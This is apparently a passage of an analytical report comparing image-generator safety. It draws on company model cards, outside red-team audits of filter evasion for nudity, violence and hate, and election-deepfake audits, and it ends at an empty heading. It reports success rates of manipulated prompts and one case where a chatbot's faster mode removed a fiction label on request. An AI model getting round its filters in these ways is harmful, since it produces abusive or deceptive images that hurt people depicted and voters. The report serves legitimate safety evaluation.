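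The figures for GPT-4o image generation are even harder to compare with later ones. OpenAI reported a score called "not_unsafe", the share of outcomes that did not violate its policy, and the table above shows the share that did. Two of the three tests used whole conversations, while the later cards describe single prompts. The conversations also included permitted requests to measure over-refusal, and it is unclear whether these count towards the safety score. If they do, they lower the reported violation rate.

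Some of the scores may not be simple percentages of test conversations. One group of 25 conversations has a safety score of 99.9%, but the closest percentages that 25 conversations could give are 96% and 100%.

The results of the three GPT-4o tests depended strongly on the choice of prompts. The violation rate was more than twice as high on the real-world scenarios as on conversations from testers trying to get around the safeguards. One would expect the opposite if disguised requests were the main problem.

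A likely reason is that everyday sensitive requests are closer to the limit of what the policy allows, where the filters let more through. On the real-world scenarios, the full safety stack wrongly refused only 0.7% of permitted requests, compared with 14.4% in the outside testers' conversations and 17.0% in the software-written ones. The chat model's own refusals made a clear difference in the outside testers' conversations but raised the safety score on real-world scenarios only from 92.9% to 93.2%.

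OpenAI's 2025 card also doesn't compare how often its newer generator and DALL·E 3 produce images that violate policy. It does compare them on demographic bias, such as how often each draws a doctor as a man. The policy had changed too, with looser rules for violence in creative work and some other borderline cases.

### What Google reports

Google publishes less about its image models. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), which covers a diffusion model that Google released a few months before Nano Banana, reports that Imagen 4 "performed similar to or better than Imagen 3" in tests for violence, hate, explicit sexualization and over-sexualization. The card at least compares images generated by the two versions, but it gives no numbers, and its wording would also be true of a model that had not improved.

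The closest thing to a version comparison for the Nano Banana models is a comparison of their underlying language models. Google DeepMind built Nano Banana 2 on Gemini 3 Flash. The original Nano Banana is the image version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the two under a single card. The change from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash therefore parallels the change from Nano Banana to Nano Banana 2.

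Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives the following changes relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Automated test | Change |
|---|---|
| Safety of written answers to text | −3.1% |
| Safety of written answers across languages | +0.1% |
| Safety of written answers to images | −2.3% |
| Tone of refusals | +3.8% |
| Unjustified refusals | −10.4% |

A minus in the safety rows presumably means fewer violations, and the last row presumably means fewer unjustified refusals. If so, the newer model became a little safer and much more willing to answer borderline questions. This reading fits Google's conclusion that the newer model outperforms the older one on safety while keeping unjustified refusals low. However, it conflicts with Google's description of the figures as increases or decreases "in performance", which would make a minus a worse result.

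These are absolute changes, and Google does not give the starting rates. A fall of 3.1 percentage points could mean that violations dropped from 4% to 0.9% or from 40% to 36.9%. Google DeepMind adds that software did the grading and that the company had improved the tests, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier Gemini model cards. Specialists who tested the model by hand found "similar or improved" safety compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

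Safety had fallen in the previous upgrade. According to the news report *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on answers to text and 9.6% worse on answers to images. The later gains can't be subtracted from these losses because Google changed the tests in between, but the losses show that safety doesn't automatically improve with each release.

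None of these Gemini figures measures the safety of generated pictures. "Image to text" means the user supplies an image and the model answers in words. The results give some indication of how well the underlying model recognizes a harmful request, and a Nano Banana model may inherit some of that ability. They don't measure the effects of the further training that taught the Nano Banana model to draw, or of the filters that check its pictures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), the card for a cheaper model, contains no safety figures for images, and neither do the cards for Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2.

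### An independent test across services

The best outside evidence comes from Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle, whose work on judges the previous section described. They used their own automated tester to try to generate nudity with DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2 at its default moderation setting. On each service, the tester made 2,500 image requests to explore different approaches, then 1,500 more using those that had worked best. People then checked the results and counted only explicit violations.

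| Service | Exploratory stage, human-verified | Final stage, automated judge | Final stage, human-verified | Rough 95% interval for the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% | 11% to 17% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% | 7% to 12% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% | 2% to 5% |

The researchers give no intervals for these rates and warn against calculating them from the number of image requests. The software requested three images for each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any of them was violative, so the final stage covered at most 500 prompts per service. The last column is calculated from that prompt count. The true uncertainty is larger, because many prompts came from the same few approaches and probably succeeded or failed together.

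GPT-Image-2 resisted manipulation best, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. DALL·E 3 and Nano Banana 2 are harder to rank because their intervals overlap. Nano Banana 2 had a slightly higher rate in the exploratory stage.

The cases the automated judge missed probably don't change the order. Dividing each final rate by the judge's recall for that service (70%, 91% and 71%) gives about 19%, 10% and 5%. This correction is crude, but GPT-Image-2 remains clearly ahead.

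These rates are higher than an ordinary user, or even a casual attacker, would see, because the software adapted to each service separately over thousands of requests and the final stage deliberately repeated what had worked. Counting a prompt as successful if any of its three tries succeeded raises the rates further. For GPT-Image-2, between about 1.1% and 3.3% of individual images must have been violative, depending on how the successes were spread over the prompts. The rates are best used to compare how often the same determined effort succeeds against each service.

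Read that way, the test supports the view that OpenAI's protection against nudity has improved. Manipulated prompts succeeded about a quarter as often on the newer service as on the older one. The researchers' test of prompts released by an earlier group also supports this view.

The comparison doesn't show when the improvement happened. The researchers used GPT-Image-1 only for calibration and other checks, and they reported no success rates for GPT-Image-1.5. The DALL·E 3 figure is also from near the end of that service's life, not from its launch in 2023. If OpenAI had strengthened its filters over those years, the original gap would have been wider.

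The nudity figures also don't support a general ranking of versions. When the same group tested self-injury and graphic violence, attacks succeeded more often against GPT-Image-2 than against DALL·E 3. Some of that difference may come from the prompts, because the researchers used a different language model to write them for DALL·E 3.

The test gives a success rate for only one Google version, so it can't show whether resistance changed between versions. Google has since released newer image models, including Nano Banana 2.1, whose model card is dated October 2026.

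Protection can differ more between companies than between versions. In the exploratory stage, the software had a human-verified success rate of 40.1% on Leonardo.ai, another hosted image service, which is about eight times its rate on DALL·E 3 and 26 times its rate on GPT-Image-2.

### When each miss does more harm

Even a clear fall in the success rate would not prove that a service had become less dangerous. The expected harm from manipulated prompts is roughly

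number of attempts × success rate × average harm per violative image

If a new version cuts the success rate of manipulated prompts by a third, as Sunburst may have done, but each image that breaks the rules does 50% more harm, total harm stays the same (2/3 × 3/2 = 1). It rises if the better generator also attracts more people who want to misuse it.

Some improvements in newer versions could make each harmful request that gets past the filters more damaging. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation, it listed three abilities as new sources of risk: making photorealistic images, transforming images that users upload, and following detailed instructions, including for text and diagrams. Images 2.5 is better at transforming uploaded images, because OpenAI designed it to keep more of the original details when it edits a picture. This helps with retouching a family photograph, but it would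 also make a malicious edit of someone's photograph harder to recognize.

To compare image quality, Google DeepMind asked people to choose between pictures from different models and turned their choices into scores using chess's Elo rating system. On general image generation, the original Nano Banana scored 929, Nano Banana Pro 1018 and Nano Banana 2 1080, each with a margin of 5 or 6 points. On the usual Elo scale, the gap between the original and Nano Banana 2 means people would prefer the newer model's picture about 70% of the time. For editing text in images, which matters for forged documents, the figure would be about 84%. These preferences don't measure harm, but a picture that looks better is often more believable too.

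More capable models have not yet made every kind of misuse practical. OpenAI tested how much dangerous knowledge the Images 2.5 models could convey by giving them existing tests for language models. The image models wrote their reasoning and final answers inside a picture, and OpenAI graded only the final answers. Neither model reached the company's "High" threshold for biological or cyber risk, though OpenAI kept the stricter biological safeguards as a precaution. In the card for Images 2.0, it had dismissed the cyber risk, arguing that image models can't create and run code in a way that would let attackers scale up.

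Better instruction-following is harder to judge because it can raise or lower the success rate. A model that follows instructions better may also follow the company's rules better. Safe completion in the thinking mode of Images 2.0 is the best example. But the same ability helps a model carry out indirect requests that an older one would have misunderstood, as Leng and colleagues found with downloadable generators. The report on Gemini 2.5 Flash linked that model's lower safety scores to tension between following instructions and enforcing policy.

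In OpenAI's own comparison, the share of adversarial prompts that ended in either a block or a violative image fell from 24.7% with Images 2.0 to 23.0% with Sunburst and 20.6% with Flare, although both new models are more capable. On those prompts, the protection seems to have at least kept pace with the models' growing ability.

The choice of prompts limits that conclusion. A comparison between versions needs requests that both can attempt, and OpenAI may have reused prompts it wrote for Images 2.0. A reused set would include few requests that became worth making only with Images 2.5, such as subtle edits that must preserve the details of a real photograph. The comparison could therefore show improvement on the older version's problems but miss problems that the new version introduced.

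## Which kinds of content are guarded best?

Sexual content is the best guarded in most published tests, while images that help someone commit a crime or deceive people are among the worst guarded. The ranking of other kinds of content depends on the service and who tests it, and varies most for hateful images.

### Nine policy areas in OpenAI's test

OpenAI reports results for its Images 2.5 models in nine policy areas. The table lists Sunburst's results from the lowest final rate to the highest.

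| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Violative image reached the user | Share of violative images that the filters missed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
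| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6.4% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |

(The last column again assumes that every block stopped a violative image.)

Political and sexual content have similar final rates, but the protection works differently. Nine in ten political prompts ended in a safe picture, which left little for the filters to stop. Only one in ten sexual prompts did, and the filters blocked almost all the rest. The final rate is the product of two shares:

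final rate = share of prompts that don't end in a safe picture × share of those that the filters miss

political: 9.6% × 3.7% ≈ 0.35%

sexual: 89.6% × 0.58% ≈ 0.52%

If a faulty update made the filters miss 10% in both areas, the political rate would rise to about 1% and the sexual rate to about 9%. Protection against sexual images therefore depends much more on the filters continuing to work well than protection against political images does.

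Some of the blocked prompts never reached the model and might have produced harmless pictures, so the 10.4% doesn't mean that the model would have drawn a sexual image for the other nine prompts in ten. The figure for political content is ambiguous too. A prompt may have produced a safe picture because the model avoided the forbidden content, because the prompt was weak, or because OpenAI's rules allow the picture.

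Wrongdoing has the highest final rate. OpenAI's card gives only the label "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing" for this category, which presumably covers pictures that show crimes or help people commit them. The smallest prompt sets that fit the percentages contain 245 prompts for wrongdoing and 193 for sexual content. With sets of that size, seven violative images would have reached the user for wrongdoing and one for sexual content. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the final rates alone are weak evidence that wrongdoing is less well guarded.

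The filters' performance is much stronger evidence of which content is guarded best. For wrongdoing they blocked 25 prompts and missed seven, while for sexual content they blocked 172 and missed one. Even if half the sexual blocks were unnecessary, the filters would have missed one violating image in 87, compared with about one in five for wrongdoing. The overall rate of violating images for wrongdoing prompts stays low mainly because the model usually draws something safe.

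Wrongdoing is also the only area where Sunburst did worse than Images 2.0. If the prompt set had 245 prompts, Images 2.0 let through six images, Sunburst seven and Flare eight. The weakness therefore seems to persist across versions, but there is no good evidence that it is growing.

Sunburst's perfect score on extremism means little. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, and a service with a true failure rate of 7% would have no failures on 39 prompts about 6% of the time.

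### An outside test gives a different order

Kharlapenko and colleagues used their automated tester on four kinds of content besides nudity. A prompt again counted as successful if any of its three images did. In most cases, people checked only a sample of the images, so the researchers corrected the judge's rates for its precision.

| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
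| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

The ranking of the services changes with the type of content. DALL·E 3 resisted self-injury prompts far better than the other two, although it was one of the weaker services on nudity. GPT-Image-2 did best on nudity, and Nano Banana 2 had the lowest rate for hate. The rates for suicide were too close to rank.

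A filter can block one subject much better than a closely related one. On Nano Banana 2, prompts for self-injury succeeded about five times as often as prompts for suicide, a difference that a single "self-harm" score would not show.

The DALL·E 3 figures for self-injury and graphic violence are not strictly comparable with the rest, because the researchers used a different language model to write those prompts after their usual one produced too few violations. They switched to find more violations, so the change probably doesn't explain why DALL·E 3 has the lowest rates in those two rows. Its rates might have been even lower with the usual model.

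The other figures are rough as well. For hate and suicide on the two newer services, each precision figure comes from 30 flagged images that one person labeled. On GPT-Image-2, the judge's rate for hate was 51.7% and its precision was 60%, and multiplying the two gives the 31.0% in the table. With 30 images, the true precision could easily be between 42% and 75%, so the corrected rate could be between 22% and 39%.

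The correction may also make the rates too low, because it applies the precision for single images to a success rate for prompts. Suppose the judge flags two of a prompt's three images, and each flag has an independent 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least one flag is right is then 84%, but the correction uses only 60%.

The correction can also narrow gaps between services. The judge flagged violent images for 54.9% of prompts on Nano Banana 2 and 38.1% on GPT-Image-2. But only 38% of its flags on Nano Banana 2 were correct, compared with 50% on GPT-Image-2, so the corrected rates are nearly the same.

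The categories rank very differently in OpenAI's results. The next table compares OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 with White Circle's figures for GPT-Image-2, which is apparently the same model in the API.

| Content | OpenAI's fixed prompts | White Circle's adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (nudity only in the outside test) | 2.07% | 1.52% exploratory, 3.27% final |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 11.2% self-injury, 7.4% suicide |
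| Violence | 1.93% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 31.0% |

The two tests give similar rates for sexual content. The outside test's rate is about ten times as high for violence and more than 80 times as high for hate, which has the highest rate of the three in that test and the lowest in the other.

Adaptive software that gets three tries per prompt should find more violations than a fixed set of prompts, but that advantage applies to nudity too, so it can't alone explain why the gap is so much larger for hate. The software may have found weaknesses in the hate filters that OpenAI's prompts did not expose. OpenAI and the researchers may also disagree about which images are hateful, but outsiders can't check because the researchers are withholding their criteria. OpenAI's low rate for hate is therefore less reassuring than its low rate for sexual content, which an outside test roughly supports.

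### Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, tested two hosted image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. They ran one test with plain requests, one with manipulated requests, and one based on Chinese regulations.

The plain test used 315 openly harmful prompts in eight categories, and an automated judge checked the images. Each service refused about 21% of the prompts. The results section gives an overall safe rate of 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream, but the report's summary gives 60.00% and 47.94%. The higher figures match 189 and 151 of the 315 prompts, so the lower ones are probably averages that weight every category equally.

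The filters guarded intellectual property best, with safe rates of up to 75%. They refused prompts for sexual content most often, at rates of up to 52%. More than 76% of the prompts for disturbing content and more than 69% of those for violence produced unsafe images.

To test manipulated prompts, the researchers used two published methods of disguising requests, with 100 prompts per method for each of three categories. They generated new prompts with the older method and used a public set for the newer one, which some of the same researchers had developed. They tried each prompt once. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced a harmful image and the percentage that the service refused.

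| Content | Method | Nano Banana Pro: harmful | Nano Banana Pro: refused | Seedream 4.5: harmful | Seedream 4.5: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Older | 3% | 3% | 4% | 22% |
| Nudity | Newer | 25% | 2% | 12% | 58% |
| Violence and gore | Older | 2% | 17% | 16% | 7% |
| Violence and gore | Newer | 25% | 10% | 19% | 57% |
| Hate | Older | 4% | 53% | 23% | 7% |
| Hate | Newer | 33% | 43% | 84% | 11% |

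Against the newer method, Seedream produced fewer harmful images than Nano Banana Pro for nudity and violence, although the difference for violence could be chance. But Seedream produced harmful images from 84% of hate prompts, which is the only reason Nano Banana Pro had a better average against this method.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless rank Nano Banana Pro far ahead of Seedream, with a score of 54.00% to 19.67%. The score is the share of prompts that ended in a harmless picture, so refusals lower it. Seedream refused more than half of the nudity and violence prompts. If refusals count as safe outcomes, the scores against the newer method are about 72% for Nano Banana Pro and 62% for Seedream.

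The scores also can't show how much manipulation helped. The researchers counted refusals as safe in the plain test but not in the manipulated one. If refusals counted as safe in both, the services would look safer under manipulation: Nano Banana Pro would score 60% on plain requests and 72% on manipulated ones, and Seedream 48% and 62%. But the two tests used different prompts, categories and judges, so these figures don't mean that disguising a request makes it less likely to succeed. To measure the effect, the researchers would have had to send plain versions of the same 100 requests.

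An automated judge scored all the images in the manipulated test, and the researchers do not report checking its scores against human labels. False alarms probably don't explain most of the images it flagged as harmful when Nano Banana Pro was tested with the newer method, since the same judge flagged images from only 2% to 4% of the older method's prompts on that service. But the newer method may have produced more borderline images, which are harder to judge.

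For the third test, the researchers wrote prompts based on China's interim rules for generative AI services. Nano Banana Pro produced an unsafe image for 27.97% of them and Seedream for 32.47%. Nano Banana Pro did best on violent and sexually explicit content (8.62% unsafe) and on terrorism and extremism (12.26%). Both services did poorly on personal rights, privacy and intellectual property.

Some of these failures may involve content that Google never meant its filter to block. The rules cover political subversion and threats to national security, for example, and Google has no obvious reason to apply Chinese political rules to users outside China.

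Intellectual property was one of the best-guarded categories with plain prompts and one of the worst-guarded in the regulatory test. The plain prompts asked openly for forbidden content, while the regulatory prompts tested implied violations, so the two tests may have measured different abilities under the same category name.

### Why protection varies with the content

A filter can recognize some violations from the picture alone. Nudity is usually one of these, because it is visible and whether it breaks the rules seldom depends on who made the picture or why. But a forged document may look exactly like a genuine one. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the filters' performance on sexual content and on wrongdoing in OpenAI's test.

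Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of harm across five functions, such as fabricating evidence and helping someone carry out a dangerous act. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average score for how fully the images achieved the intended harm was between 4.50 and 4.63 for every function. Scores for usefulness to the harmful purpose varied more, from 3.57 for false evidence to 4.09 for material meant to persuade people. None of the functions was well guarded, so the lower score for false evidence probably reflects image quality more than the filters, since small mistakes can ruin a forged record more easily than a persuasive poster.

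Visibility can't fully explain how well each kind of content is guarded. On GPT-Image-2, manipulated prompts for violence succeeded far more often than those for nudity, even though graphic violence is about as easy to see. In the study of downloadable models by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool separated harmful images from harmless ones about equally well for the two.

A clearer policy may explain part of that difference. All the services that Kharlapenko and colleagues tested consistently prohibit nudity, which is one reason they chose it for their main comparison. Violence is harder to prohibit because it appears in legitimate films, games, news and history. OpenAI relaxed its rules on violence in creative work when it launched GPT-4o image generation. Its filters now have to separate acceptable from unacceptable violence, and a threshold low enough to block every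 forbidden picture would also block many permitted ones.

Ma and colleagues observed something similar in Nano Banana Pro and Seedream. Both services often drew fights and combat, but usually not blood or visible injuries. The researchers interpret this as a failure to understand violent intent. But the companies may have deliberately chosen to allow violence unless it is graphic, in which case the filters worked as intended.

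The order of the categories can also depend on how strictly testers define a harmful image. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted even mildly harmful images, sexual prompts had the second-highest success rate of their five categories, at 47.6%. But only 6.0% of the images from those prompts were extreme, compared with 20.4% for hate and 15.7% for self-harm, so sexual prompts would have ranked fourth if the researchers had counted only extreme images.

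Those models had no external filters, so the differences also show that some content is harder to generate, and a low success rate can mean only that the generator is bad at drawing the content. Prompts for gore produced violent images 89.2% of the time, but prompts for self-harm produced self-harm images only 34.5% of the time. The self-harm prompts produced violent images about twice as often, at 71.9%. On a hosted service, a violence filter might therefore stop many self-harm requests even if the self-harm filter missed them.

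People also agree less about some kinds of content, particularly hate and stereotypes, so companies have less consistent labels for training and testing their filters. *Whose View of Safety?*, a study by Google researchers, shows how this can affect protection. It compares how 637 people from different groups rated 1,000 prompt-image pairs with the judgments of raters trained in safety policy and of two automated classifiers.

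The policy raters and both classifiers all labeled 68% of the pairs about bias safe, compared with 38% of those about explicit sexual content and 35% of those about violence. Some of the bias pairs may have been harmless, but the policy raters and classifiers also missed a larger share of what the diverse group considered harmful for bias than for the other subjects. The researchers chose pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often people would disagree about ordinary images. A filter could match a company's policy raters almost perfectly and still let through many images that the people shown in them would find demeaning.

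Visibility and human disagreement are properties of the content, so they can't easily explain why one service guards the same kind of content well and another guards it badly. Manipulated prompts for self-injury succeeded 47.0% of the time on Nano Banana 2 and 0.9% on DALL·E 3, though self-injury is no harder to see on one than on the other. The likely causes are differences in the companies' policies, in how well the generators draw the subject, and in how much work went into the filters. Google's model card for Nano Banana 2 doesn't list self-harm as a policy area, although "dangerous content" may cover it.

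Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes how much effort it puts into guarding each kind of content, but the effort appears uneven. For example, OpenAI offers approved organizations a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI also reports that the monitor enforcing its special policy on biological risks in Images 2.5 has precision and recall comparable to those of its text-based monitor, but doesn't give the figures.

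OpenAI's public moderation tool does not rate images for harassment. Both of its harassment categories apply to text only, according to OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*. OpenAI built the tool on GPT-4o, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, and GPT-4o can interpret images. The gap may reflect OpenAI's choices about what to train and test, or the difficulty of defining harassment in a picture, more than an inability to process images. The filters inside ChatGPT may cover harassment better, since OpenAI's test includes abuse as a policy area.

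The White Circle tests also suggest that OpenAI's progress has been uneven. GPT-Image-2 did much better than DALL·E 3 on nudity, about the same on hate, and worse on self-injury and graphic violence. OpenAI may have put more work into sexual content, or it may have relaxed its policies elsewhere. GPT-Image-2 could also have done worse on violence because it is a more capable generator and draws violent scenes more clearly than DALL·E 3. The published results don't show which of these explanations is correct.

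## How do the services handle false election images and public figures?

The Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan US law and policy institute, tested six image generators on false election scenes in spring 2026 and again that October, shortly before the midterm elections. All six produced fakes in the spring. By the October test, only OpenAI had made real safety improvements, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026).

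Audits of political images are harder to interpret than audits of nudity because companies disagree about what to forbid. Many of the images counted as failures are ones the service would generate for anyone who asked, without any need to defeat a filter.

### The Brennan Center's two rounds

The researchers started from false claims that recur in US elections, such as rigged voting machines and mass voting by noncitizens. Lawrence Norden, one of the authors, described the method to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. They asked chatbots how to make such content convincing, then asked them to write 100 prompts for it. Most of the chatbots refused to write the prompts, but xAI's Grok wrote them. The researchers then tried the prompts on tools that make images, video and audio.

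Every tool produced some convincing fakes. The fakes included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Norden said the services often added persuasive details nobody had requested, such as government seals.

In October the team reran its image prompts. The table combines the accounts in Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, and EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

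| Service | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes | Cartoons, and an outright refusal of the fake memo in the slower mode |
| Gemini | Fakes with a visible watermark | More realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Fakes | Little change |

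The title of Ahmed and Doyle's article overstates these results. One service became safer, two made convincing fakes easier to create, and three barely changed. Of the two that got worse, only Meta AI became more likely to make a picture it had previously refused. Gemini was already making fakes in the spring, and its new ones are more dangerous because they look better and carry no visible label. Their invisible watermark helps only people with a tool that can read it. Most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not recognize AI-generated images, even their own.

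The Meta AI result is also weak evidence that the service's filters changed, because it comes from one prompt and the same filter can produce different results on different tries.

ChatGPT's improvement is more convincing because it was consistent across the election fraud prompts. A cartoon of ballot fraud can still make a political point, but it can't pass for a photograph of the event. Producing a cartoon instead of a photorealistic image resembles the safe completion that OpenAI introduced with Images 2.0.

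Most of the Brennan Center's findings concern requests that a service fulfilled without resistance. The researchers wanted prompts that would make the fakes convincing, not fool a filter. The best example of a defeated safeguard involved the fake memo. In the first round, ChatGPT's slower mode would make the memo only with a label marking it as fiction and refused to remove the label, but the faster mode removed it on request. OpenAI had fixed this by October.

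The researchers also found partial refusals, in which a service drew most of the requested scene but left out the incriminating detail. Runway, for example, replaced ballots with ordinary mail. Ahmed found that another service would restore the missing detail. Many tests would count a partial refusal as a safe outcome, which is correct for the single image. But tests that stop at the first image, including any that cover only one company's service, would miss the restoration.

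### Voting scenes and candidates in 2024

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate and disinformation, ran a similar audit in March 2024. It wrote 40 prompts about that year's presidential election. Half asked for pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations, and the other half asked for scenes of election fraud or voter intimidation.

The researchers tested each prompt on four tools, for a total of 160 test runs. They spent a day learning common manipulation techniques beforehand. In each run, they tried a plain request first and then manipulated versions of it. A run counted as a failure if either kind of request produced a misleading picture. The picture had to match the basic intention of the prompt, and at least two of three researchers had to agree that it looked realistic and could mislead people.

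| Tool | Voting scenes | Candidates | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 13 of 20 (65%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Microsoft Image Creator | 15 of 20 (75%) | 0 of 20 | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| ChatGPT Plus | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0 of 20 | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| All four | 47 of 80 (59%) | 19 of 80 (24%) | 66 of 160 (41%) |

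(The counts follow from the published percentages, and the candidate figures for DreamStudio and for all four tools follow by subtraction.)

Midjourney failed in 65% of its 40 runs, counting plain and manipulated requests together, and its failure rate was the same for voting scenes and pictures of candidates. With DreamStudio, voting scenes were only slightly easier to obtain than pictures of candidates. Nearly all of the overall difference between the two categories comes from ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator, which blocked every candidate picture but produced many of the voting scenes.

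ChatGPT Plus is the only tool for which the published results separate the two kinds of request. In the plain round it made two pictures, neither of them photorealistic, so all 11 of its failures must have come from manipulated prompts. This is close to a strict test of robustness, because the filters did not fail on plain requests for voting scenes but failed on 11 of 20 after the researchers changed the wording. The filters did not fail on requests for candidates in either round, although with only 20 runs the true failure rate could have been as high as 17%.

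The contrast probably exists because a candidate has a name and a face. A blocklist can catch the name, and facial recognition can catch the face if a user describes the person instead. A picture of ballots in the wrong place has no such identifiers, so the filter has to detect what the scene would suggest to a viewer, and rewording the prompt can hide that more easily.

For the other three tools, the combined rates could reflect weak policies, weak filters or both. DreamStudio rarely refused a prompt. Its rate was fairly low because drawing errors made its pictures look unrealistic, so a better image model with the same filters would have had a higher rate.

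The researchers were also inconsistent about policy. They concluded that all four tools were failing to enforce their own rules against misleading content, but wrote elsewhere in the report that the pictures of discarded ballots, riots and long voting lines did not appear to violate those rules. Both statements could be partly right, because a ban on "misleading" pictures doesn't make clear which pictures it covers. For example, a picture of a long line can illustrate a true story about a polling place or support a false one.

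Michigan Public (2024) reported in August that Grok had fulfilled a request for a picture of ballot-box stuffing, while ChatGPT Plus had refused the same request, citing election fraud and illegal activity. Because the request was undisguised, the different responses show that the two services had different rules or enforced them differently, but not which had the more robust filters.

### From banning public figures to allowing them

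In January 2024, OpenAI announced that DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates, according to Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*. Kayser-Bril's organization, AlgorithmWatch, tested popular generators before that year's European elections and found that two of the largest providers were not following measures they had recently announced.

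In the month before the 2024 US election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests under the ban for pictures of the candidates on the two main tickets (Greene et al., 2025). The count measures demand, but it doesn't separate malicious requests from harmless ones, and many of the users probably wanted a joke.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation in March 2025, it dropped its general ban on depicting public figures and let them opt out by filling in a form. This moves the work from the company to the person depicted. A president's staff can easily submit the form, but a candidate for local office may not know it exists.

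The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University measured the results of such changes across companies. It asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) published the results on 9 October 2025:

- Grok allowed all fifteen.
- Meta AI declined only one, the singer Taylor Swift.
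- ChatGPT allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York.
- Gemini had been among the strictest until Google's image release that month, after which it made realistic pictures of Biden, Trump, Swift and others.
- Sora, OpenAI's video app, made videos only of people who had opted in.

These were plain requests, so the differences come mainly from policy. OpenAI's two products are the clearest example, because the company set a loose rule for still pictures and a strict one for video. In its reply to CJR, OpenAI cited the greater risk of deception and misuse of people's likenesses in very realistic video and audio. The article also mentions one case of real manipulation, in which Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, used more sophisticated methods to make deepfakes on Sora within a day of its release.

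Asking for a picture of someone at a protest is also a mild test, because the picture may be false but isn't necessarily damaging. A service that allows it might still refuse to show the same person committing a crime. The Tow Center measured whether the services would depict public figures at all, but not how damaging a false image users could get.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, has tested more damaging material. In *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) asked Nano Banana Pro for pictures supporting 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands. Less than two weeks after its release, the model produced pictures for all 30. In an earlier NewsGuard comparison on 20 false news stories, Grok produced pictures for 16, Midjourney for 9 and DALL·E for 2.

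OpenAI's later generator did far worse than DALL·E in a NewsGuard test. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (October 2026) reports that the generator made images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. That same month, the Brennan Center named OpenAI as the only company that had improved.

The two findings are compatible because the Brennan Center's published examples are mostly about voting, while NewsGuard's test was about candidates. Together with the 2024 audit, they suggest that OpenAI's protection has almost reversed. In 2024, ChatGPT blocked every picture of a candidate, even when researchers manipulated the request, but allowed more than half of the voting scenes. In 2026, it turned voting scenes into cartoons and produced most of the requested false pictures of candidates. The testers, prompts and scoring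 all differed, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but its direction fits the policy change of March 2025.

OpenAI's own failure rate for political content is 0.35% for the Sunburst model. This may also be consistent with the NewsGuard result, because OpenAI's rules may allow an unflattering invented picture of a candidate.

### Satire, news and political expression

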